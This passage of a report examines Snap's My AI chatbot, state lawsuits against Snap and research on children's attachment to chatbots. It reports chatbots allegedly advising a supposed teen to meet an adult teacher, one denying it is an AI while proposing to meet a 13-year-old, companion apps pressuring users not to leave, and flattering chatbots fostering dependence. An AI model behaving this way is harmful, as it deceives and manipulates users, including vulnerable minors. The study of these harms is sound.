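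The investigators' other results resemble the Post's. My AI allegedly advised a test account posing as a 15-year-old girl on how to flirt with her adult Spanish teacher and suggested asking him to meet outside school. It also gave detailed answers about trying to conceive to an account with stated ages of 10 and 12. The tests took place about two years after Snap announced its first safeguards. If Utah has described the tests accurately, those safeguards left serious gaps.

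Snap replied that it had "no higher priority than the safety of Snapchatters", according to States Newsroom's *Previously redacted details in Utah's Snapchat lawsuit are now public* (2025). It said it had added safety and privacy protections to My AI since April 2023 and continued to monitor it. Snap also accused Utah of using the lawsuit to get around a federal ruling that had blocked the state's age-verification law for social media. These statements do not address the specific allegations about the pop-up or the eight-year-old, though companies facing lawsuits often save such answers for court.

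### A supposedly internal warning

In late July 2025, Utah made public most of the previously redacted text in its Snapchat lawsuit. The state's news release, which appeared in Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*, highlighted internal comments about My AI. Senior engineering managers had called the rollout "reckless" because of insufficient testing. Employees had also warned that the chatbot "hallucinates answers" and "can be tricked into saying just about anything". Deseret News (2025) and States Newsroom both repeated the quotations.

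But the last phrase had been public for more than two years. Snap used those eight words in its launch announcement, and Fortune (2023) printed them on 27 February 2023. An employee may have written the sentence during development, before Snap put it in the announcement, or may have been repeating what Snap had already published. The date of the internal message would settle this, but Utah's release does not include it.

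Either way, the phrase is weak evidence that Snap hid the problem. The word "reckless" is far more damaging, because Snap's published warnings don't suggest that its own managers thought the testing was inadequate. The public admission could even help Utah on another point, since it proves that Snap knew about the weakness seven weeks before it gave the chatbot to all its users, including children.

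The coincidence also shows that a public disclosure may tell a product's users very little. Journalists and readers of Snap's announcements saw the blunt warning. A girl who found My AI in her chat list that April would have seen a pop-up, but the wording Vice reported did not mention hallucination or tricks. The phrase is also missing from the privacy page.

Even the blunt version would have prepared her for the wrong danger, because "can be tricked" suggests that the chatbot misbehaves when someone tries to make it. In Utah's test, it misbehaved after a supposed eight-year-old simply mentioned an age.

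### What has happened in court

On 19 June 2025, eleven days before Utah sued Snap, the company filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) against two Utah officials in federal court. Snap argued that the state's enforcement effort violated its First Amendment rights.

The State of Utah (2025) asked the federal court to stay out of the dispute, arguing that nothing of substance had happened in the federal case before the state case began and that Snap could raise the same constitutional defences in state court. Bloomberg Law's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026) reports that Judge Jill Parrish agreed and dismissed Snap's suit on 24 March 2026. She also found that Utah had not sued in bad faith, according to MLex's *US judge dismisses Snap lawsuit against Utah over child safety enforcement* (2026).

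The decision was about which court should hear the dispute, so it did not settle whether Snap had misled anyone about My AI. The Daily Universe's *Judge rejects Snap Inc.'s attempt to block Utah's lawsuit* reported that Utah's own case was expected to continue. No ruling on the truth of the My AI allegations has been reported since, and Snap can still make its free-speech argument to the state court.

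### Other states, and West Virginia

Most of the other state lawsuits against Snap appear to focus on parts of the app other than My AI. New Mexico sued in September 2024 over the sexual extortion of children. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2025) followed in April 2025 and relies on a state law that identifies five addictive design features. In September 2025, the Kansas Attorney General's *Kobach sues Snapchat for deceptive practices that harm children* (2025) accused Snap of falsely presenting Snapchat as safe for children.

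Three more states sued Snap in 2026. Texas alleged in February that Snap promoted the app as safe for children over 12 despite its addictive features and inappropriate content (Bloomberg Government, *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety*, 2026). Arkansas alleged in June that Snap had deceptively designed the platform to addict minors (Platt, *Arkansas files lawsuit against Snapchat parent company*, 2026). Pennsylvania's suit, filed in August, challenges Snapchat's age rating in app stores and draws on an account that an investigator opened while posing as a 13-year-old (Stanciuc, *Pennsylvania sues Snap over Snapchat's teen age rating*, 2026). Nevada's supreme court rejected Snap's appeal in February, allowing that state's older suit to proceed (Nevada Attorney General, *Attorney General Ford Wins Major Court Victory*, 2026).

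West Virginia's attorney general, JB McCuskey, filed the state's lawsuit in Kanawha County on 5 November 2026. Only part of the complaint concerns My AI. *West Virginia attorney general sues Snapchat over teen sextortion deaths* (McElhinny, 2026) reports that he filed it a day before the anniversary of the death of Bryce Tate, a 15-year-old victim of sexual extortion on Snapchat. The extortionist allegedly posed as a 17-year-old girl, and nothing in the published account connects My AI with Tate's death.

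That part largely follows Utah's. West Virginia alleges that Snap released My AI to minors after only brief testing, and it cites the Post's column, by then more than three and a half years old. It also refers to reported tests in which the chatbot denied being an AI, claimed to be a real 25-year-old man and proposed meeting a supposed 13-year-old. This would be a worse failure of disclosure than anything in Utah's tests, because the chatbot would have denied being an AI while trying to arrange a meeting with a child. But Bot Mutiny's account does not specify who ran those tests or when, so it is hard to tell whether the current version would do the same.

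West Virginia wants civil penalties, a permanent injunction and court-ordered safety changes. The attorney general's announcement did not include a response from Snap, and the state has not yet proved its claims.

Both states describe OpenAI as the company that receives My AI's conversations. West Virginia's complaint is recent, which suggests that OpenAI still supplies at least part of the chatbot, probably alongside Google.

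## How young users become attached to a chatbot

Snap instructed My AI to act as a kind friend and placed it above users' human friends in the chat list. But a teenager can talk to such a product every day without relying on it emotionally, or rely on it heavily while using it for only ten minutes a day. Research often fails to distinguish between frequent use, seeking support, attachment and dependence.

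### Four things that are easy to confuse

Of the possible signs of attachment, frequent use is the easiest to measure because the operator's records show it. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. But *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment or a central role for the chatbot in managing someone's emotions.

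Researchers usually find out whether people seek support from chatbots by asking them. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that a third of 2,028 British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. A girl who asks a chatbot for comfort after a bad day and then phones her sister is seeking support, but this does not suggest that she depends on the chatbot.

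Attachment has a much stricter meaning in psychology than in most writing about chatbots. Khan and Blagrove (2026), in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads*, take their definition from the psychologists John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth. Ainsworth described an emotional bond as lasting, important to the person, and directed at a particular figure whom nobody else can replace. The person wants to stay close to that figure and is distressed by separation. The bond is an attachment only if the figure also provides security. The person goes to the figure for comfort when frightened, ill or tired (a safe haven) and, at other times, feels secure enough to explore (a secure base).

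Khan and Blagrove agree with an earlier review that no current relationship between a human and a robot meets this standard. Time spent together is not enough to show attachment, since even infants don't always become attached to the person who feeds and changes them most.

Most chatbot studies use looser measures of attachment. Kirk and colleagues asked people each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. *Beyond Overlap* describes the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, which includes the item "I often ask AI to show more feeling and affection". This item is more about wanting affection than about having a source of security. In this research, "attachment" usually means fondness for a particular chatbot and some distress at losing it.

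Dependence differs from attachment in that the person loses control over their use or the use harms the rest of their life. Fang and colleagues measured two forms separately: emotional dependence, which is distress when apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, and problematic use, which is compulsive use with harmful consequences. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 20-item scale covering loss of control, withdrawal symptoms, using the chatbot to change one's mood, and negative effects. Emotional reliance overlaps with both attachment and dependence. It begins when someone turns to the chatbot for comfort so regularly that going without it is distressing or the chatbot displaces other support.

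Many questionnaires blur these distinctions. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that scales often measured something other than what they were meant to measure. One questionnaire combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend", so a high score could mean compulsion, fondness or both. Labels can also mislead. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), the young adults the researchers classed as dependent still disagreed, on average, with the statements about dependence.

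Measures for teenagers are newer and no better validated. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* adapts questions about craving another person, often a romantic partner, by replacing the person with AI. Five experts approved the new wording, but their approval can't show that a teenager's longing for a chatbot works like longing for a partner.

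### The design features under suspicion

Six features come up repeatedly as possible causes of attachment, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

| Feature | Best evidence | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Correlation | Emotional dependence |
| Agreement and flattery | Experiments on adults | Trust, advice-seeking, satisfaction with other people |
| Memory | Experiment on adults, with mostly no effect | Distress at separation and related feelings |
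| Name and persona | Experiment on adults that tested personality together with other features | The same |
| Claims of feeling | The same experiment | The same |
| Messages that discourage leaving | Experiments on adults | Time and messages after saying goodbye |

*How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that a companion chatbot is available at any hour for little or no money, and that its users need not worry about annoying it. Dagnino and colleagues report that people who see AI as more available also tend to be more emotionally dependent on it. But the dependence could come first, since someone who already depends on a chatbot has more reason to notice that it is always there. An operator could test directly whether availability increases dependence by closing the chatbot overnight for half of its adult users.

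*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment on the effects of flattery, with 1,364 American adults. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a flattering chatbot that affirmed their views, while others had a neutral chatbot, one that challenged them, or none. People generally preferred to take their problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with the flattering chatbot than with the neutral one. Those with the flattering chatbot also rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70, although they spent no less time with other people.

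These effects are small, but three weeks is a short time, and the researchers did not measure distress at losing the chatbot. Another 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) similarly found that users trusted a flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. An operator that simply gives users the replies they rate highest will therefore tend to end up with a flattering chatbot.

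Kirk and colleagues varied a chatbot's personality and its claims of feeling at the same time. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, by adding a pattern of numbers to its internal calculations at different strengths. The versions ranged from a cold, formal chatbot to one that joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the relationship. Each of the 2,028 adults in the study talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

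Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones raised distress at separation by about 6 points on a 100-point scale and the feeling of being understood by about 10. The effect was largest at half strength, and the warmest version put some people off. Over the month, people found the warm versions less engaging, and their advantage over the cold ones shrank from 11 points to 4, but distress at separation grew. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they saw in 23% of participants. They estimate that warmth produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people who received a warm version.

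Much of the growth in distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to an ending. The trial also cannot show whether jokes, claims of feeling or something else caused the effect, and it did not test the effect of giving the chatbot a name. The result still matters to operators, because a company that licenses a typical 2025 model gets a moderately warm character before it writes a system prompt. The median model released that year scored 0.28 on the same scale of warmth, where 0.5 had the greatest effect.

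Surprisingly, memory had almost no effect on attachment in the same trial. Half of the versions could draw on earlier conversations, and users clearly noticed. Memory did make the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and made people slightly more likely to feel that AI is conscious. Warm versions without memory also seemed to know their users better than cold ones did, so the feeling of being known, which people credit to memory, may come partly from warmth.

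Some companion apps also make it awkward to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, said goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps after a few exchanges of small talk. On average, five of the apps answered 37.4% of goodbyes with appeals to guilt or curiosity, or other pressure to stay, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, the wellness app Flourish, never did. The audit can't show whether the companies asked for such replies or the models learned them from human conversations in their training data, but Flourish's result suggests that an operator can avoid them.

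The same team then had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion built on GPT-4 and say goodbye after fifteen minutes. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a plain farewell from the chatbot, and 98 seconds when it replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, not enjoyment. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave. This is strong evidence that such messages prolong a session, but the claim that they create attachment is still only an argument. The pushiest messages also made people more inclined to quit the app.

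### How young adolescents respond to a chatbot that claims to care

All of those experiments involved adults. Children may respond more strongly, because they are still learning to judge what others think and feel. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) reviews research suggesting that people of any age are more likely to believe a responsive machine has a mind when they lack company, and that young adolescents are especially sensitive to trouble with friends and family. It cites a study of Snapchat's My AI by Vanhoffelen and colleagues as evidence that teenagers under 15 sometimes describe chatbots as friends much like their human ones.

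They also cite experiments by van Straten and colleagues in which a robot told children that it lacked human psychological capacities. The children then saw it as less human, felt less close to it and trusted it less. Disclosure therefore looks more promising for children than for adults, for whom the value of AI-identity reminders is in doubt. This may be because children have more to learn from being told what a machine can't feel.

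Kim, Xie and Yang tested a similar idea with text. They recruited 284 American parent-child pairs online. The children were 11 to 15 years old, with an average age of 13, and half were boys. Nine in ten had used ChatGPT, and 58% had used a companion app.

Each child and parent read two conversations, in random order, between a chatbot and a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas for a group project. GPT-4.5 wrote both conversations, which were almost the same length. In the relational version, the chatbot said that it cared and was proud of her, and told her, "I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." In the transparent version, it said that AI doesn't experience feelings and described what many students go through. In both versions, it encouraged her to talk to the group. The children rated each chatbot from one to five.

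| Rating | Relational | Transparent | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.018 |
| Likability | 4.39 | 3.78 | 0.040 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.021 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.250 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.011 (not significant) |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the chatbot's style explains, after excluding variation due to the other factors in the analysis. By the usual conventions, the effect on closeness is large and the others are small. But the gaps in human-likeness and closeness are almost equal, at 0.73 and 0.79 points, so the large difference in their effect sizes probably comes from how the researchers adjusted for age, gender and parents' education.

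The same adjustment casts doubt on one of Kim, Xie and Yang's main conclusions, that children found the two styles similarly helpful. If they did, operators could switch to a transparent style without a drawback. But the gap in helpfulness is larger than the gap in trust, which was significant. With about 280 children and the spread of ratings the study reports, a simple comparison of the average helpfulness ratings would almost certainly be significant too. Children may well find a transparent style somewhat less helpful, though 3.88 out of 5 is still a good score.

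Of the children surveyed, 66.8% said they would rather use the relational chatbot, 13.8% chose the transparent one, and 19.4% liked both equally. The share who preferred the relational chatbot falls to about 60% if the 31 children who wanted neither or weren't sure are included. Parents were more cautious, but 53.4% of those who expressed a view also preferred the relational chatbot for their child.

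The children who chose it had somewhat worse family relationships, according to their parents. They scored 46.6 on a scale where the average is 50, against 51.9 for those who chose the transparent chatbot. They also reported more stress (55.8 against 51.6) and more anxiety (51.3 against 44.9). Their friendships were weaker than those of the children who liked both styles. Depression did not clearly differ, and the difference in social isolation was too uncertain to rely on.

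Kim, Xie and Yang describe relational chatbots as especially appealing to vulnerable adolescents. Those who preferred the relational chatbot did score as more vulnerable than those who preferred the transparent one, but preference explained only about 3 to 5% of the variation in these scores, and the relational group's anxiety score of 51.3 was almost exactly average. The about 35 children who chose the transparent chatbot were the more unusual group, because they were calmer than most.

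The experiment cannot show that anyone would become dependent, because the children never talked to either chatbot and chose between them after a few minutes of reading. A first impression could be a poor guide to later reliance, since in the four-week trial with adults, early appeal faded while distress at separation grew. A single survey also cannot establish whether unhappiness draws children to warm chatbots. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reviews one study of Chinese adolescents that suggests it does. In that study, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression.

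### What teenagers write about their companions

To learn how attachment develops over months, researchers have had to rely mostly on what users write about it. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities on the discussion site Reddit. They scored the posts by keyword, which left 9,884, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each author was probably between 13 and 17, using clues such as a stated age or a mention of parents. From the posts that passed, the model extracted 17,053 quotations, which came from 3,930 posts. Software grouped most of the quotations by meaning, and the researchers sorted the groups into seven overlapping themes:

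- the chatbot as a source of comfort that is always available (1,553 posts)
- teenagers' particular vulnerability, and their reactions to age restrictions (401)
- roleplay that affects identity, memory and emotions (664)
- characters that turn a conversation romantic or sexual (801)
- emotional dependence that disrupts relationships and wellbeing (844)
- guilt, stigma, lost time and trouble at school (1,730)
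- updates, subscriptions and outages that affect attached users (584)

The counts can't be used to estimate how common any of this is. People with strong feelings about a chatbot are more likely to post about it, and the keyword search scored posts higher for combining themes such as attachment and distress. The instructions for choosing quotations also prioritized dependence. Nobody verified the posters' ages. In a check of 1,000 posts, about 95% of those that GPT-4o-mini labelled as teenage were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have labelled that way.

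The posts are more useful for showing how attachment feels. One user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. Another had a panic attack when they found the site was down. The posts also describe benefits. One user practised romantic conversations with the chatbot and then found the courage to confess to a crush.

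Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that a chatbot feels like a partner when it combines replies that fit the moment, a shared history and a recognisable character. They have not tested this, and memory had little effect in the four-week trial. But some Reddit users kept biographies and copied out old chats so that a character wouldn't forget them. Four weeks may be too short to build a history worth protecting, or memory may matter mainly to people who are already attached.

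### When the supplier changes the model

When a supplier retires a model, a companion chatbot that runs on it may lose the jokes, turns of phrase and emojis that made it familiar to a girl who uses it. It may still mention her dog by name, because the operator stores such facts. She may not know that a supplier exists, so she has no way to anticipate the change.

The best-known case happened in OpenAI's own app, ChatGPT. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model and initially removed its predecessor, GPT-4o, from the standard menu. Many users protested, including some who had grown attached to GPT-4o's personality, and OpenAI restored the model for paying customers. One Reddit user whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied compared the update to an unwanted breakup.

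*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) examines Reddit posts about this change and an earlier one at the companion app Replika. Users who described their chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to express poor mental health and a longing for the old version. The reaction to GPT-5 was milder than the reaction to Replika's removal of a sexual roleplay feature. When asked to imagine various losses, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology. They expected to mourn only a pet more. They did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed, which suggests that they were imagining something closer to grief than to annoyance with a product.

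OpenAI controlled both the app and the model, so it could bring the old version back. Snap could not do that with a model that OpenAI or Google had withdrawn. A supplier may cut off an operator for good reasons, as OpenAI did with the maker of the Kumma teddy bear, but a child attached to a toy would find that it had stopped talking just as suddenly.

An operator can announce a model change early, offer the old and new models side by side while both are available, and let users save their conversations. This won't satisfy everyone. One Reddit user expected that a character re-created on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion. An operator that runs an open-weight model can avoid unwanted changes by keeping the same version for as long as it likes, but it also keeps that version's safety flaws.

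## How many minors rely on chatbots, and with what effects

Reddit posts show what reliance on a chatbot feels like, but not how many young people experience it. Measuring that requires surveys of children who were not selected for their interest in chatbots. Researchers have conducted many such surveys since 2025. The shares they report vary widely, from 5% to 72%, mostly because the surveys asked different questions.

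### What the surveys asked

The most detailed American survey is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), which covers children as young as nine. The organisation's earlier survey, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), asked teenagers about companion chatbots. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of American teenagers who live with their parents. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, surveyed more students, but only at schools enrolled in its own programmes. Two other surveys include young adults. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports one by the research organisation RAND, and *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes one by Gallup.

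Outside the United States, Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) surveyed children for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, in *Talking to machines*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published its own results in *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026). The largest sample comes from schools in Ontario, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa study finds AI use for emotional support may signal youth distress*.

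| Survey and date | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup (Gault), published November 2026 | 16 countries, ages 15–22, over 16,000 people | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
| Ofcom, published May 2026 | UK, ages 8–17 | Using AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | 11% |
| The Jed Foundation, October 2025–April 2026 | US, middle and high school, over 5,500 students | Using AI when they felt "sad, stressed, or lonely" | Nearly 3 in 5 |
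| Common Sense Media, March 2026 | US, ages 9–17, 1,204 children | "How often do you use AI for…?" (discussing feelings or personal problems) | 37% of AI users, at least occasionally |
| The same survey | The same children | "Who would you ask or chat with first" about feelings or personal problems | 5% chose an AI chatbot |
| University of Ottawa, May 2025–March 2026 | Ontario, grades 4–12, 39,761 students | Turning to a chatbot for help with feelings or relationships | 21% |
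| Herbert and colleagues, February–March 2026 | Australia, ages 10–17, 1,950 children | Ever using an AI companion | 8% |
| McBain and colleagues, November 2025 | US, ages 12–21, 1,009 people | Using AI chatbots for mental health advice | 19.2% |
| McClain and colleagues, September–October 2025 | US, ages 13–17, 1,458 teenagers | Ever using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Common Sense Media, April–May 2025 | US, ages 13–17, 1,060 teenagers | Ever using an AI companion | 72% |

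The share of minors who had used an AI companion was nine times higher in the American survey of 2025 than in the Australian one. The Australian sample included younger children, but the surveys also defined companions differently, which probably explains more of the gap. In the Australian survey, Herbert and colleagues counted only products marketed mainly for friendship, emotional support or romance, such as Character.AI. In the American survey, Common Sense Media defined a companion by how people use it, and its examples included role-playing with characters from a favourite show, according to a presentation by Michael Robb, who co-wrote the survey. Kim, Xie and Yang interpret this definition as covering ChatGPT when a teenager uses it to talk about her day.

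The Jed Foundation's highest figure is hard to interpret because a student can use AI while stressed without wanting comfort from it. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) quotes a 17-year-old who turns to a chatbot when she feels overwhelmed and asks it to put her tasks in order. NPR also reports that nearly two thirds of the students used chatbots for schoolwork and also turned to them for company or when in a difficult mood. In the foundation's own July figures, only a little over one in ten talked to AI for companionship.

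British survey results also vary with the wording. Ofcom's 11% is apparently a share of the children who use AI, which would make it about 6% of all children. But The Star's *Third of children who use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that in a poll for the phone company Vodafone, 31% of chatbot users aged 11 to 16 agreed that they would describe the chatbot as like a friend. A child might agree with that description simply because the chatbot is polite.

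### From trying a chatbot to preferring it

Common Sense Media's 2026 survey asked the same children about increasing degrees of reliance, so it shows most clearly how the share of children falls as reliance increases. Some of its percentages cover only children who use AI, and this report converts those to shares of all children aged 9 to 17.

| Behaviour | Share of all children |
|---|---|
| Have used some form of AI | 86% |
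| Have used an AI chatbot | 67% |
| Have used AI to discuss feelings or personal problems | 32% |
| Do so at least once a week | 11% |
| Do so every day | 4% |
| Would take feelings or personal problems to a chatbot first | 5% |

For feelings and personal problems, 56% of the children surveyed would go first to a trusted adult, 32% to a friend, and 5% to a chatbot. That 5% is about 60 children in the sample, but the same share of the roughly 38 million Americans of that age would be nearly two million. The share choosing a chatbot rises to 14% among children who often feel lonely and 16% among those who rate their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10.

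None of these questions quite measures emotional reliance, since a child might prefer the chatbot but rarely use it. Common Sense Media came closer when it asked AI users how hard a month without AI would be, and 20% said very or somewhat hard. But many of them may have been thinking about homework, since 16% of those who use AI for homework have trouble starting or finishing it without AI.

Internet Matters (2025), a British online safety organisation, reports that 15% of children who have used chatbots would rather talk to one than to a real person. That is three times the American figure, but "a real person" could mean anyone, so some of these children might prefer a chatbot to a stranger but not to a sibling.

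Surveys that include young adults tend to overstate how common these uses are among minors. HealthDay's *13 Percent of U.S. Teens, Young Adults Use Generative AI* (2025) reports that 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 in an earlier RAND survey had used generative AI for mental health advice, but the share was 22.2% at ages 18 to 21. If the ages were evenly spread, only about 7% of the minors had done so. The rise to 19.2% in the later survey probably reflects real growth, though the researchers also seem to have changed the question. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (2026) reports that 42.8% of those who sought such advice in the later survey did so at least monthly. That is about 8% of everyone surveyed.

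Surveys may also undercount minors' use of chatbots. Researchers usually reach children through their parents, and Herbert and colleagues warn that children may under-report AI companions they are hiding at home. RAND researcher Jonathan Cantor says in *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) that many young people appear to seek mental health advice from chatbots without any adult knowing.

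### Lonelier children use chatbots more

Nearly every survey that covers both chatbot use and well-being finds that children who use chatbots for support are worse off than those who don't. In Ontario, 57.7% of students who sought emotional support from AI met the study's criteria for serious emotional problems, compared with 29.2% of other students. In the Jed Foundation's survey, students who used AI for companionship or when in distress were lonelier than other students and more often reported having had suicidal thoughts. Gallup also found more loneliness among people who used AI as a companion.

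Common Sense Media found a milder pattern for AI use of any kind. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Average happiness was 7.9 out of 10 for daily users and 8.5 for children who never used AI. Age may explain some of this gap, because teenagers are more likely to use AI every day (29%, compared with 17% of children under 13) and may be less happy anyway.

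The Ontario result could arise even if chatbots had no effect on students' moods. Among 1,000 students with the same proportions as the sample, about 352 would have serious emotional problems, and 122 of those would seek support from AI. About 90 of the other 648 would do the same. Students with serious emotional problems could plausibly be that much more likely to turn to chatbots, at 35% compared with 14% of the others, and this alone would explain the whole gap. But the numbers would be the same if using a chatbot had caused the emotional problems of some of the 122.

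The Ontario team adjusted for demographics, loneliness, use of AI for schoolwork, and students' sense that they matter to other people. After the adjustment, serious emotional problems were 26% more common among emotional users, compared with almost twice as common in the raw figures. The adjusted figure may still overstate the effect of chatbots, since it can't account for something nobody measured, such as a divorce at home. But if chatbots harm students by making them lonelier, comparing equally lonely students will hide part of that harm.

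### Which studies can separate cause from effect

Researchers can test in several ways whether loneliness leads to chatbot use, chatbot use leads to loneliness, or both.

| Study design | What it can establish | What could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One survey | Whether loneliness and chatbot use occur together | Either could cause the other, or bullying could cause both |
| Repeated surveys of the same children | Which change came first | A breakup could raise chatbot use in March and loneliness in May |
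| Random assignment to a chatbot or another activity | Whether the chatbot changes loneliness | A few weeks of assigned use may differ from years of chosen use |
| Random assignment to extra human support | Whether relieving loneliness reduces chatbot use | The support may simply fill the child's evenings |
| Comparison before and after a company cuts off access | Whether losing the chatbot changes loneliness | Users may move to another app |

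*A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that surveying long-term companion chatbot users once, even with questions about their past, is not the same as surveying them repeatedly. It puts a study of chatbots and social connection among Danish high-school students in the same category, because that study also collected its data at a single point in time.

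Repeated surveys of minors are rare. The Chinese study already described suggests that distress leads to dependence on AI, not the reverse. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the link may run both ways, with unhappy children seeking out AI and its use then making their problems worse. She and her colleagues have a study of middle schoolers in one state awaiting publication.

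The best evidence on whether chatbot use leads to loneliness, or loneliness to chatbot use, comes from adults. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When loneliness was measured with a single question about emotional isolation, an increase in chatbot use predicted an increase in loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict later connection. Loneliness and chatbot use could each increase the other, but it is at least as likely that a single question is too noisy a measure to show this. The finding that lonely people turn to chatbots therefore looks firmer than the finding that chatbot use makes people lonelier.

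*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt supported by a chatbot at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But they also became more anxious about social interaction, and this anxiety predicted more loneliness later. The link between chatbots and anxiety could appear even if no student changed, provided some students were always more anxious than their classmates and always used chatbots more. The researchers tried a model that would have accounted for this by comparing each student with their own average, but the software couldn't reach a stable solution.

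A company's decision can also create something close to an experiment. Robb notes that Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors in November 2025. Researchers who had surveyed 17- and 18-year-old users beforehand could have compared how loneliness changed in the two groups, which differ little except that the 17-year-olds lost access. This would be a better test of the chatbot's effect than a study of teenagers who quit by choice, because people often quit when their lives improve.

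### What the trials found, and what carries over to minors

The participants in every multi-week trial discussed here were adults. Fang and colleagues at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) collected more than 300,000 messages during their four-week trial. Participants who used ChatGPT more each day tended to end the trial lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable.

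This result is correlational, even though it comes from a randomised trial. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Lonelier people may simply have talked longer. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

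*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) did include such a comparison, assigning 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games every day for three weeks. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on people's social lives. A trial of this size can reliably detect only fairly large differences, of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, so a small effect in either direction remains possible. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is a reason to be cautious about calling companions inherently addictive, though people with no interest in a companion before the trial are the least likely to miss it.

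The trials are a reasonable guide to which effects chatbots might have on minors, but not to the size of those effects. Fang and colleagues' participants averaged about five minutes a day, while the British children in the Vodafone poll reported an average of 42 minutes a day chatting with AI, some of it presumably for schoolwork. Adults also tend to have settled friendships, while a 13-year-old is still learning to form them. If a chatbot takes time from that learning, the harm might not appear for years, and a four-week trial would miss it. Arizona State University's *AI companionship poses risks for teen development, study shows* (2026) describes a paper in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health* that raises this concern. Nobody has followed children for long enough to test it.

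The finding that flattery from a chatbot made adults slightly less satisfied with other people may apply best to minors, because it came from comparing versions of a chatbot and not from people's own choices. But only a trial with minors could show whether the effect is larger for them. Such a trial could be ethical if it compared two chatbots that teenagers already use, or offered some of them a weekly activity with other teenagers. Neither design would require giving a chatbot to anyone who didn't already have one.

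### How good is the evidence of benefit?

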